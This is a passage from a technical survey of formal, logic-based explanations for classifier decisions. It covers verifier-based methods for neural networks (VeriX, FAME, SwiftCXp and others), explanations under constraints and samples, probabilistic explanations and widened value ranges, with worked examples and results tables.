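If x₁ falls by a while x₂ and x₃ rise by b and d, the class changes once 4a + b + d exceeds 2. Under l∞ with ε = 0.35, moving all three features gives at most 6 × 0.35 = 2.1, which is just enough, but moving any two gives at most 1.75. The only CXp is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and fixing any one feature guarantees the class. At ε = 0.45, moving x₁ and one other feature gives up to 2.25, so the CXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Under l₁, the sizes of the three changes can add up to at most ε. Moving only x₁ has the largest effect, so the class cannot change until ε exceeds 0.5.

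The number of AXps can fall as ε grows. In the l∞ column it falls from three to one, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's statement that the number never falls. Every weak CXp does remain a weak CXp at larger distances, and every weak AXp remains a weak AXp at smaller distances.

### Verifiers as the entailment check

An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of the original that the network classifies differently. A neural-network verifier is a program that finds such an example or proves that none exists, and developers of these programs have competed on shared test problems for years. With distance-restricted explanations, a verifier can perform each entailment check by searching for an adversarial example that leaves the candidate explanation's features unchanged. The algorithms for finding and listing explanations stay the same. *Logic-Based Explainability*, a 2024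 survey, concludes that explaining a decision is now as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of features to check.

Complete verifiers search the on/off settings of the network's units until they reach an answer. Incomplete ones calculate bounds layer by layer, which is faster, but the bounds may be too loose to give an answer. If a verifier runs out of time or returns "unknown", the program keeps the feature. The result is still a weak AXp, though it may contain features that a better verifier would free.

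Huang and Marques-Silva tested deletion with the verifier Marabou on 45 networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, over ten times as many as in the founding experiment. But each network had only five inputs, so an explanation took five checks, while an image needs hundreds.

### VeriX

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the method to MNIST digits and images of German traffic signs (GTSRB). It also uses deletion and Marabou, and its main addition is the order in which it tries to free the pixels. It sets each pixel to zero, or inverts it, and measures how much the network's confidence changes. It then tries to free the pixels with the smallest effect first, so the influential ones tend to stay in the explanation.

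The table gives average sizes and times, with ε at 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for signs. Each digit image has 784 pixels and each sign image has 1,024.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, by sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| VeriX, by sensitivity, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106.1 | 385.2 | 858.4 |
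| Anchor | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |

The incomplete verifier made explanations much longer for digits but hardly longer for signs. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller ε used for signs, where simple bounds are often tight enough.

They also pasted Anchor's explanations onto other images from the same dataset. Over 1,000 such changes per explanation, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations kept their class every time. The same table lists VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to changes within ε. Pasting in a new background changes pixels by far more, so the percentages do not show how VeriX's explanations would do in Anchor's test.

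Each pixel that VeriX keeps comes with an adversarial example, which the verifier found when VeriX tried to free that pixel. For a handwritten 1, these examples showed which pixels ruled out an 8, a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels lay in the black background, as in the founding experiment. For traffic signs, the explanations lay mostly within the sign.

### Fewer checks, or several at once

Deletion checks pixels one at a time, and each check depends on the earlier results. VeriX+, the successor described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free half of the remaining pixels in one check. If that fails, it splits the half and tries again. For a given pixel order, this gives the same explanation as deletion with fewer checks. VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, which sometimes finds a smaller explanation but takes longer.

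Another way to save time is to run checks in parallel, as Yacine Izza and colleagues did in 2024. One round of parallel checks can identify many pixels that must stay fixed. If freeing one more pixel allows a change of class, it will still do so whatever the program frees later. Parallel checks are less useful for choosing pixels to free, because freeing two pixels together may allow a change of class even if freeing either one alone doesn't. In the three-feature example with l∞ and ε = 1.5, suppose x₁ is fixed. Freeing x₂ or x₃ alone never changes the class, but freeing both allows x₂ + x₃ = 5, which exceeds 4x₁ = 4.

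*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses parallel checks to find CXps. Its program, SwiftCXp, first uses the verifier to find an adversarial example and fixes the pixels that the example leaves unchanged. It then orders the remaining pixels and looks for the shortest initial stretch that, when left free, still allows the class to change. The last pixel of that stretch is necessary, and every pixel after it can be fixed. Binary search would find the stretch in about ten checks for an image of a digit, but SwiftCXp tests up to 30 stretches of different lengths at the same time. Towards the end, it tests up to 30 individual pixels in parallel and, if all of them are necessary, adds them to the CXp at once.

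| Network | ε | Pixels in CXp | Binary search: seconds | Binary search: unfinished | SwiftCXp: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, small dense | 0.08 | 66 | 75 | 35% | 91 |
| digits, dense | 0.08 | 186 | 611 | 20% | 588 |
| digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | none finished | 100% | 933 |
| signs, dense | 0.15 | 216 | none finished | 100% | 68 |
| signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | none finished | 100% | 18 |

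The time limit was four hours, and the averages for binary search exclude unfinished runs. So on the two dense digit networks, parallel search was hardly faster on the images that both methods could explain, and its main benefit was that it always finished.

These CXps are much longer than those of tree ensembles, where changing one or two features was often enough. Here no pixel may change by more than ε, so many pixels have to change slightly at the same time. By duality, each pixel in a CXp belongs to an AXp that contains no other pixel of that CXp, so a CXp with 572 pixels implies at least 572 AXps.

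To find a smallest CXp, Izza and Marques-Silva add the distance limit to the usual MaxSAT formula as a hard constraint, which requires encoding the network in logic. When only a verifier is available, they use the hitting-set loop from the section on listing explanations, with the roles of AXps and CXps swapped.

### Merging similar units

Shrinking the network can also shorten the checks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave alike and gives each merged unit a range that covers all of them. The smaller network then produces a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the other classes' ranges, the fixed pixels guarantee the class in the original network too.

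Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden units and two classes. The input (0, 1, 1) scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed and feature 1 free, the hidden units range over [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. The class 1 score is the sum of these units with weights 2, 1 and 1, so it lies between 15 and 22. Merging all three units into one with range [3, 7] and total weight 4 widens the score's range to [12, 28].

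| Fixed features | Hidden units | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 |
| 2 and 3 | all merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
| 3 | all merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
| 3 | first two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

The fully merged network is enough to prove that {2, 3} is a weak AXp. For {3}, its ranges overlap, so it can't show whether {3} is also a weak AXp. Separating the third unit again removes the overlap, which proves that feature 3 alone is enough. Simply joining ranges this way is not valid for every network, so the actual method also adds bounds on the error that merging introduces.

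When the ranges overlap, the program runs the original network on the input that appears to change the class. If the class really changes, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some merged units and repeats the check. The program produces the same explanation as plain deletion if neither method runs out of time.

| Dataset | Seconds, original network | Seconds, with merging | Time limit for sizes | Pixels, original network | Pixels, with merging |
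|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The smaller explanations in the last column are due to the time limit. Both methods keep every pixel they have not checked when time runs out, and merging lets the program check more pixels by then.

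Refinement is necessary because a verifier can prove too little using a heavily reduced network, which leaves explanations larger. MNIST explanations averaged 507 pixels when the network kept 10% of its units and 286 when it kept 50%.

### FAME: freeing many pixels with one set of bounds

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a safe way to free many pixels at once without first choosing an order. For each rival class, an incomplete verifier called CROWN computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score can rise above the predicted class's score within distance ε. This bound gives a safety margin for the rival and the most of that margin each pixel could use up. Any set of pixels can be freed together as long as the sum of these maximum amounts stays within the margin for every rival.

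In the paper's example, the margins against two rivals are 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Uses against rival 1 | Uses against rival 2 | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program first frees pixel 3, whose largest share is the smallest, and then pixel 1. Together they use 5 of the 10 points and 11 of the 20. Adding pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12, above the limit of 10, so pixel 2 stays fixed. This rule is optimal for two classes, as it was for linear classifiers. With more classes, finding the best choice is an NP-hard packing problem, but a MILP solver that found the optimum freed, on average, at most about nine more pixels than this rule.

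The bounds are loose when every pixel may vary, so FAME first calculates them for inputs in which at most m pixels change, and uses them to free at most m pixels. It then recalculates the bounds, allowing the freed pixels and a limited number of others to vary, and repeats this until it can free no more. Next, it checks the remaining pixels one at a time with CROWN. An optional last step uses VeriX+ and a complete verifier to remove any pixels that are still unnecessary from the explanation.

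| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, dense | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| signs, dense | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

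FAME gave smaller explanations for three of the four networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The gain in speed is clearer, and reaches a factor of 25 on the convolutional network for signs. However, these networks are small. The dense ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, which is as many units in total as the largest networks of 2018.

The harder test was ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from the verifiers' competition with five convolutional layers and about 6,200 ReLU units. VeriX+ always ran out of time or memory on it. With ε at 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The complete procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, but the paper reports an average of only 241 for it, so the two averages presumably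 cover different sets of images. The average explanation therefore contains roughly 550 or 780 pixels, more than half of the image in either case.

The GTSRB network explained in this way in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* may be larger than ResNet-2B. A later paper describes it as having two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 128 units. That makes 24,704 ReLU units, four times as many as in ResNet-2B, though in fewer layers. Explaining one of its decisions took almost three hours on average. The number of units in explained networks grew from 20 to thousands within a few years, but verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art image models.

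### Guarantees against one chosen class

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the class to rule out. For a stop sign, the user might name "60 km/h" because that mistake would be dangerous, even though the nearest other class may be "no passing". The paper's program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards the named class. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without the named class's score reaching that of the predicted class.

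Adding pixels to the list can only make a change easier, so the program can use binary search, which takes about ten checks for a digit. In an example with 16 pixels, it rejects the first 16 and the first eight, accepts the first four, and ends with the first five.

The result is a set of free pixels, and fixing all the others guarantees that the original class outscores the named one. This set is neither an AXp nor a CXp. A third class could still win, so Wang and colleagues' summary that the classification persists "even if" these pixels change holds only against the named class. They report over 30% better fidelity than existing methods, in tests that included digits, letters and traffic signs.

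### Does a small distance explain anything?

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove very little about other inputs. A change of 2/255 in brightness is invisible, so an explanation of a ResNet-2B decision covers only near-copies of one photograph. It does not guarantee the class for another photograph of the same object, even if the pixels in the explanation match exactly. And if ε is small enough, the AXp is empty. Wu and colleagues found this for one handwritten 0 at ε = 1%, where every pixel was irrelevant. An empty AXp shows that the network's classification is stable around the image, but not why the network classified it as a 0.

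Wu and colleagues reply that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Most combinations of pixel values are noise that no camera would produce, and a guarantee that covers them has to fix many pixels. Small changes do occur in practice. For example, one of their networks estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and with ε at 5% the explanation covers modest changes in brightness due to the weather.

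This is a good argument against using all inputs, but a weaker one for using a small distance. Moving a digit one pixel to the left gives a realistic image far outside any of these limits, while adding faint random noise gives an image inside them. Huang and Marques-Silva also offer a more modest reading that fits the evidence better, in which an AXp is a minimal set of features that, once fixed, leaves no adversarial example within ε. On this reading, the explanation shows where the network is fragile around one image.

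Wu and colleagues also suggest showing how the explanation changes with ε, instead of choosing one value. For the handwritten 0, they coloured each pixel by the largest ε at which it was still irrelevant, and the shape of the digit appeared among the most sensitive pixels.

### Minimal circuits instead of minimal inputs

The same tools can be used to search for circuits, which in interpretability research are parts of a network that reproduce the whole network's behaviour on some task. Researchers usually find circuits by removing components and testing the rest on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the circuit's scores stay within a tolerance of the network's for every input within distance ε of the chosen images. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use a verifier to bound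 the difference between the two outputs.

The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. A component is a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets. TaxiNet is the aircraft task, and the CIFAR-10 network is ResNet-2B.

| Dataset | Components | Sampling: size | Sampling: passed verification | Proof: size | Proof: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
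| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

Sampling took less than a third of a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere within the set distance. The proved circuits needed only one to three more components on average. As with pixels, the result depends on ε. When Hadad and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05 for MNIST, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

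Minimality is harder to establish for circuits than for AXps because adding a component to a circuit can break its guarantee, whereas adding a feature to a weak AXp never does. In the paper's toy example, a network combines several components by exclusive or and always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ and two others both compute x₁. The circuit of all three is correct because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of them makes the circuit wrong, even though the component that computes x₂ is correct by itself. Deleting components one at a time could therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

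A stricter definition avoids this problem. Researchers often set the components outside the circuit to zero. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to work for every combination of values that these components can take on a range of inputs at least as wide as the range being tested. If the definition also allows values from different inputs to be mixed freely, adding components never breaks a circuit, so deletion gives a subset-minimal one.

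A blocking set is a set of components whose removal leaves a network that is no longer a valid circuit. A duality then holds here as well, since a smallest circuit is a smallest hitting set, meaning a smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets with up to three components in an MNIST network and used the MaxSAT solver RC2 to find a smallest hitting set for them. Its size is a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. Some of the circuits found by deletion had exactly this size, which proves that no smaller ones exist.

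## Impossible inputs and long explanations

An AXp for a census record has the same weakness as an AXp for an image: its guarantee covers inputs that cannot occur, such as a husband who has never married. Methods for images deal with this by considering only inputs within a set distance, but this works poorly for census records because an impossible record may differ from a real one in a single feature. A rule such as "husbands are married" excludes these records directly. Such rules can also shorten an AXp because there are fewer possible exceptions to rule out.

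### Adding a constraint to the definitions

Let φ be a constraint on inputs, and suppose that the instance v satisfies it. X is a weak AXp under φ if

for all x that satisfy φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Y is a weak CXp under φ if

there exists x that satisfies φ such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A program only has to add φ to the formula in each entailment check. The duality between AXps and CXps still holds, for the same reason as with a distance limit.

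Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved that a constraint affects the two kinds of explanation in opposite ways:

- Every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under φ. If X guarantees the class for all inputs, it does so for those that satisfy φ. X is therefore a weak AXp under φ, and deletion reduces it to an AXp under φ.
- Every CXp under φ contains an ordinary CXp. The witness for a CXp under φ is also a witness under the ordinary definition. The set is therefore an ordinary weak CXp, and deletion reduces it to an ordinary CXp.

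The converse of each statement is false. Suppose the class depends on whether the sum of three 0/1 features a, b and c is odd or even, and a always equals b. For the input (1, 1, 1), {a} is an ordinary CXp. Under the constraint, a and b must change together, which never affects the class, so the only CXp is {c}.

### A separated man

Yu and colleagues use a small decision list that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year:

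- If status is married, then high.
- Else if sex is male and relationship is not husband, then low.
- Else high.

The instance is a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", and the prediction is low. Changing any one of these three features makes the prediction high, so the ordinary CXps are {status}, {relationship} and {sex}, and the only AXp contains all three.

Now add two rules: husbands are married, and people who are not in a family are not married.

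| Features changed | New record | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | married man, not in family | high | impossible |
| relationship | separated husband | high | impossible |
| sex | separated woman, not in family | high | high |
| status, relationship | married husband | high | high |

The CXps are now {sex} and {status, relationship}. Their minimal hitting sets, {sex, status} and {sex, relationship}, are the new AXps. Sex and status are enough because a separated man cannot be a husband, and the list predicts "low" for every separated man who is not a husband.

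Yu and colleagues instead use the single rule that any man who is not in a family is separated. They give {status, relationship} as a CXp under this rule, but that set is not minimal. The rule still allows a separated husband, so changing the relationship alone is enough. The rule fits all six records in their example table, but it is false because it would exclude every bachelor who is not in a family.

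### Rules mined from data

To find rules automatically, Yu and colleagues remove the class column from a dataset and treat each value of each feature in turn as the target to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists the shortest if-then rules that hold for every record. They tested this on 62 datasets, made from 24 public ones by dividing numerical features into four, five or six intervals. With rules limited to five feature values each, they found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, and finding them took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets.

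They then explained three kinds of classifier: decision lists, boosted trees, and binarised neural networks, whose weights and hidden-unit outputs are all 1 or −1. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation without and with the rules.

| Dataset | Kind | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | AXp | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
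| | CXp | 1.00 → 1.60 | 1.10 → 2.13 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| Compas | AXp | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| | CXp | 1.01 → 1.15 | 1.06 → 1.15 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
| Lending | AXp | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| | CXp | 1.00 → 1.41 | 1.00 → 2.04 | 1.35 → 1.90 |
| Recidivism | AXp | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |
| | CXp | 1.00 → 1.23 | 1.17 → 1.67 | 1.42 → 1.82 |

In extreme cases, the smallest AXp shrank from 17 features to two, and the smallest CXp grew from one feature to 15. The growth of the CXps matters because earlier experiments found many CXps with a single feature and presented their brevity as an advantage. Some of those CXps may have relied on descriptions of people who could not exist.

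These results depend on the rules being true. On unseen records, the average rule was right about 99% of the time. But with nearly 2,000 rules, a new record would break almost 20 of them on average if the errors were spread evenly across datasets. If an instance breaks a rule, no permitted input matches all of its values, so the guarantee is empty.

Yu and colleagues partly address this by showing the user which rules an explanation relies on. The program finds these by applying deletion to the rules. A person who knows the subject can then reject a false rule, such as the one about bachelors.

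### How constraints can multiply explanations

Constraints can also create AXps that no ordinary AXp contains. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with 21 yes/no features that returns the value of the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. For the input with all ones, the only ordinary AXp is {21}. Under the constraint, any ten of the other features also guarantee the class, which adds 184,756 AXps.

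A program that tries to drop feature 21 first will therefore return ten features instead of one. It can avoid this by finding an ordinary AXp and then shrinking it under the constraint, as in the proof above.

The explosion happens when a program uses the constraints to exclude impossible inputs but ignores what they imply about the explanations themselves. Cooper and Amgoud say, less precisely, that ignoring constraints causes it. In another of their examples, a classifier gives class 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and the constraint is that only women can be pregnant. The decision for a pregnant woman has two AXps, "woman" and "pregnant". The second is redundant because everyone it applies to is a woman.

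Their solution compares explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They define three kinds of explanation:

- A coverage-based explanation is a weak AXp under the constraints such that no other weak AXp for the instance covers all the same inputs and more.
- A minimal one contains no smaller coverage-based explanation.
- The preferred ones are a selection of minimal ones, with only one from each group that has identical coverage.

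"Woman" covers everyone whom "pregnant" covers and others too, so only "woman" remains. In the example with 21 features, only {21} remains. Both AXps for the separated man remain because neither covers the other, since some separated men are in a family and some men outside a family are not separated.

Comparing coverage makes explanations harder to check. Checking a weak AXp is coNP-complete, but checking that it is coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete (the second level of the polynomial hierarchy), because the program has to find an input that rules out each candidate with wider coverage. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most one of these Π₂ᵖ checks per feature, and requiring it to be minimal adds up to two SAT calls per feature. Cooper and Amgoud report no experiments, so it is unclear how large a classifier this approach could handle.

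### Explanations from a sample

Another way to exclude impossible inputs is to consider only inputs in a sample, such as a table of real records. The definitions stay the same, except that "for all x" and "there exists x" refer only to inputs in the sample. A program can then compute explanations from the classifier's output for each input in the sample, without its formula, so the method works even when the classifier's owner keeps its details secret.

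Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, use a sample of seven inputs. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), with class 1, and four rows have class 0:

| Row | Differs from the instance on |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

Each set in the last column is a weak CXp, and the minimal ones, {1, 2} and {1, 4}, are the CXps. By duality, the AXps are {1} and {2, 4}.

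To find one AXp, the program starts with every feature fixed and counts, for each row of another class, the fixed features on which that row differs from the instance. It drops a feature if all the counts would stay above zero without it. This takes time proportional to the size of the table. Finding a smallest AXp is still NP-hard, and the researchers use a MaxSAT solver for it.

The guarantee covers only the sample. If the row (1, 0, 1, 1) is added with class 0, {1} is no longer even a weak AXp, because the new row agrees with the instance on feature 1. The AXps become {1, 2} and {2, 4}. CXps are safer because their witnesses stay in the table when rows are added. A new row can at most show that a smaller change is enough, as this one does by reducing {1, 2} to {2}.

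Cooper and Amgoud also describe how explanations computed from a sample can conflict. Suppose a sample of animals contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus. The explanation might be that the mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that the eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so it matches both explanations. Formal explanations were meant to remove this kind of flaw, and ordinary AXps avoid it because an input that matched AXps for two different classes would have to be assigned both.

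Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 datasets with up to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million rows. Listing all the CXps took at most 250 seconds for 23 of the datasets, but almost nine hours for the slowest. Once the program had the CXps, it found one AXp in at most 72 seconds and 10,000 in at most 140 seconds. The tests used the classes recorded in the datasets, so they explained patterns in the data rather than the decisions of a trained classifier.

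### Allowing some exceptions

An AXp can also be shorter if its guarantee allows exceptions. A weak probabilistic AXp is a set X such that at least a fraction δ of all inputs that agree with v on X have class c. With δ = 100%, this is an ordinary weak AXp.

In the truth-table example from the first section, the class is 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true, and the instance (1, 0, 0) has class 0. These are the shares for every set of fixed features:

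| Fixed features | Share with class 0 |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| {1} | 1/4 |
| {2} | 1/2 |
| {3} | 3/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

With a threshold of 70%, {3} is enough, whereas the AXp is {2, 3}. But adding feature 1 to {3} lowers the share of inputs with class 0 from 3/4 to 1/2. Fixing x₁ = 1 removes (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which both have class 0, and leaves one input of each class. Fixing more features cannot introduce exceptions to an ordinary AXp, but here it can lower the share by removing inputs that support the class.

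As a result, deletion no longer guarantees a minimal set. Suppose a program starts with all three features and tries to drop 2, then 1, then 3. It keeps feature 2, because {1, 3} falls short of the threshold. It then drops feature 1 and keeps feature 3, which leaves {2, 3}, even though feature 2 could now be dropped. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents one pass of deletion as enough to reach a locally minimal set, from which no single feature can be dropped. In this example, one pass does not reach even a locally minimal set, so the program may have to repeat it.

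A locally minimal set may not be minimal either. Take two features with the values 0, 1 and 2, and a classifier that gives class A if both features or neither of them equals 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing both features guarantees A. Fixing only one gives A for a third of the matching inputs, but fixing none gives A for five of all nine inputs. With a threshold of 50%, deletion therefore keeps both features, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

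For classifiers in general, finding a smallest probabilistic AXp is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting. Decision trees are easier because each input follows only one path. A program can count the matching inputs on each path by multiplying the numbers of allowed values, then add up the counts. Izza and colleagues used this method to find locally minimal explanations in about 0.01 seconds or less. For each tree and threshold, at least 96% of these explanations were truly minimal, so the problem with deletion seldom matters in practice for trees.

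How much shorter the explanations become varies widely. The table gives average numbers of features for three kinds of classifier. For naive Bayes, the program shortened only AXps with more than seven features.

| Classifier | Dataset | AXp | Threshold 95% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Decision tree | adult | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Decision tree | letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
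| Naive Bayes | agaricus | 10.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Decision diagram | lending | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Decision diagram | xd6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Exact counting is usually too slow for random forests and binarised networks. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) instead estimates the share by approximate counting or by sampling with a bound on the error. For binarised networks, this made explanations one third to two thirds shorter than AXps.

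The percentages give every combination of feature values equal weight, so a 95% explanation may fail for far more than 5% of real people, or for none of them. Impossible inputs can only make an ordinary AXp longer than necessary. They matter more here, because a large number of them with class c can raise the share above the threshold and hide exceptions among real people.

### Do people understand these explanations?

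Studies in which people use AXps or CXps to understand a classifier are hard to find, and researchers usually measure explanation length instead. Yu and colleagues write that shorter explanations are "presumably easier to interpret by humans". In November 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues still treated interpretability as succinctness, while noting that interpretability is subjective and has no formal definition.

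For naive Bayes classifiers, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* sets target lengths of nine, seven and four features, based on the idea that people can handle about seven items, give or take two. That figure comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how many items people can distinguish or remember. Miller's paper does not show that someone refused a loan could understand or check a list of seven features.

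The closest studies with human participants concern other systems. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. It found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter, but it treats preference and effectiveness as separate questions because people may prefer less effective explanations. It also cites a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with "why" explanations. However, people who received them were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

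## Value ranges and guaranteed changes

An AXp fixes each of its features at one exact value, and a CXp lists the features to change but not their new values. Entailment checks can widen the values in an AXp to ranges and find new values for a CXp.

### Widening an AXp

In the iris model of Ignatiev and colleagues, the AXp for the setosa flower fixes petal length at 1.4, although every length below 2.45 gives the same class. An inflated explanation gives the whole range. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* defines it as an AXp X together with a set Eᵢ of allowed values for each feature i in X. Each Eᵢ contains vᵢ, and

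for all x: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Each set must also be as large as possible, so that adding any other value would break the guarantee.

The algorithm starts with an AXp and widens one feature at a time. For a categorical feature, it adds each other value in turn and keeps those that pass the entailment check. For a numerical feature, it first tests whether the range can extend to the top of the domain. If not, it raises the upper limit in small steps until the check fails, then goes back one step. It extends the lower limit the same way. Binary search would need fewer checks, and for tree ensembles the algorithm needs to test only the intervals between thresholds.

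For example, suppose a classifier grades students on a final score, which is the higher of their mark for an optional research project and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The AXp is {quiz, project}, since the project guarantees a score of at least 8 and a quiz mark of 5 keeps the weighted sum at or below 8.5.

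To widen the range of quiz marks, the program has to allow for marks of 10 in both the exam and homework. The weighted sum is then 0.3 × quiz + 7, which reaches 9 at a quiz mark of about 6.67. With steps of 0.2, the program stops at 6.6. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project secures the B anyway. The inflated explanation is a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8.

The researchers tested this on 35 random forests with 100 trees each. Widening took 7.7 seconds on average, and 144 seconds for the slowest dataset. The average gain in coverage, meaning the share of possible inputs that match the explanation, ranged from a factor of about 5 to 5 × 10³⁸. The largest figures are less impressive than they look because gains multiply across features. Widening 23 features 50-fold each multiplies coverage by about 10³⁹.

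### Narrowing a CXp

For a CXp, the program starts with the whole domain of each feature and removes values as long as the remaining values still allow another class. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg, the only AXp is {age, weight}, which widens to ages from 60 to 80 and weights from 80 to 150 kg. The CXp {age} narrows to ages below 60, and the CXp {weight} narrows to weights below 80 kg.

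These ranges satisfy a version of the hitting-set duality. Every inflated AXp shares a feature with every inflated CXp, and for at least one shared feature their ranges do not overlap. Otherwise, we could give every shared feature a value that lies in both ranges, and the resulting input would have class c according to the AXp and another class according to the CXp.

This argument relies on every combination of values in the CXp's ranges changing the class. The definition requires only one such combination, so ages from 20 to 65 would also qualify as an inflated CXp, even though that range overlaps with the AXp's range of 60 to 80. Izza and colleagues therefore restrict the duality to ranges without such useless values.

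### Why the order of features matters

The order of widening affects the resulting ranges when features can compensate for one another, although it makes no difference in the example of the student's grade. Suppose a bank scores income and savings from 0 to 10 and approves a loan if the two scores add up to at least 10. An applicant with 8 for each gets the loan, and the AXp contains both features. If the program widens income first, it can lower the minimum income score to 2, but savings then have to stay at 8 or more because 2 + 8 is 10. If it widens savings first, the minimum savings score drops to 2 and income has to stay at 8 or more.

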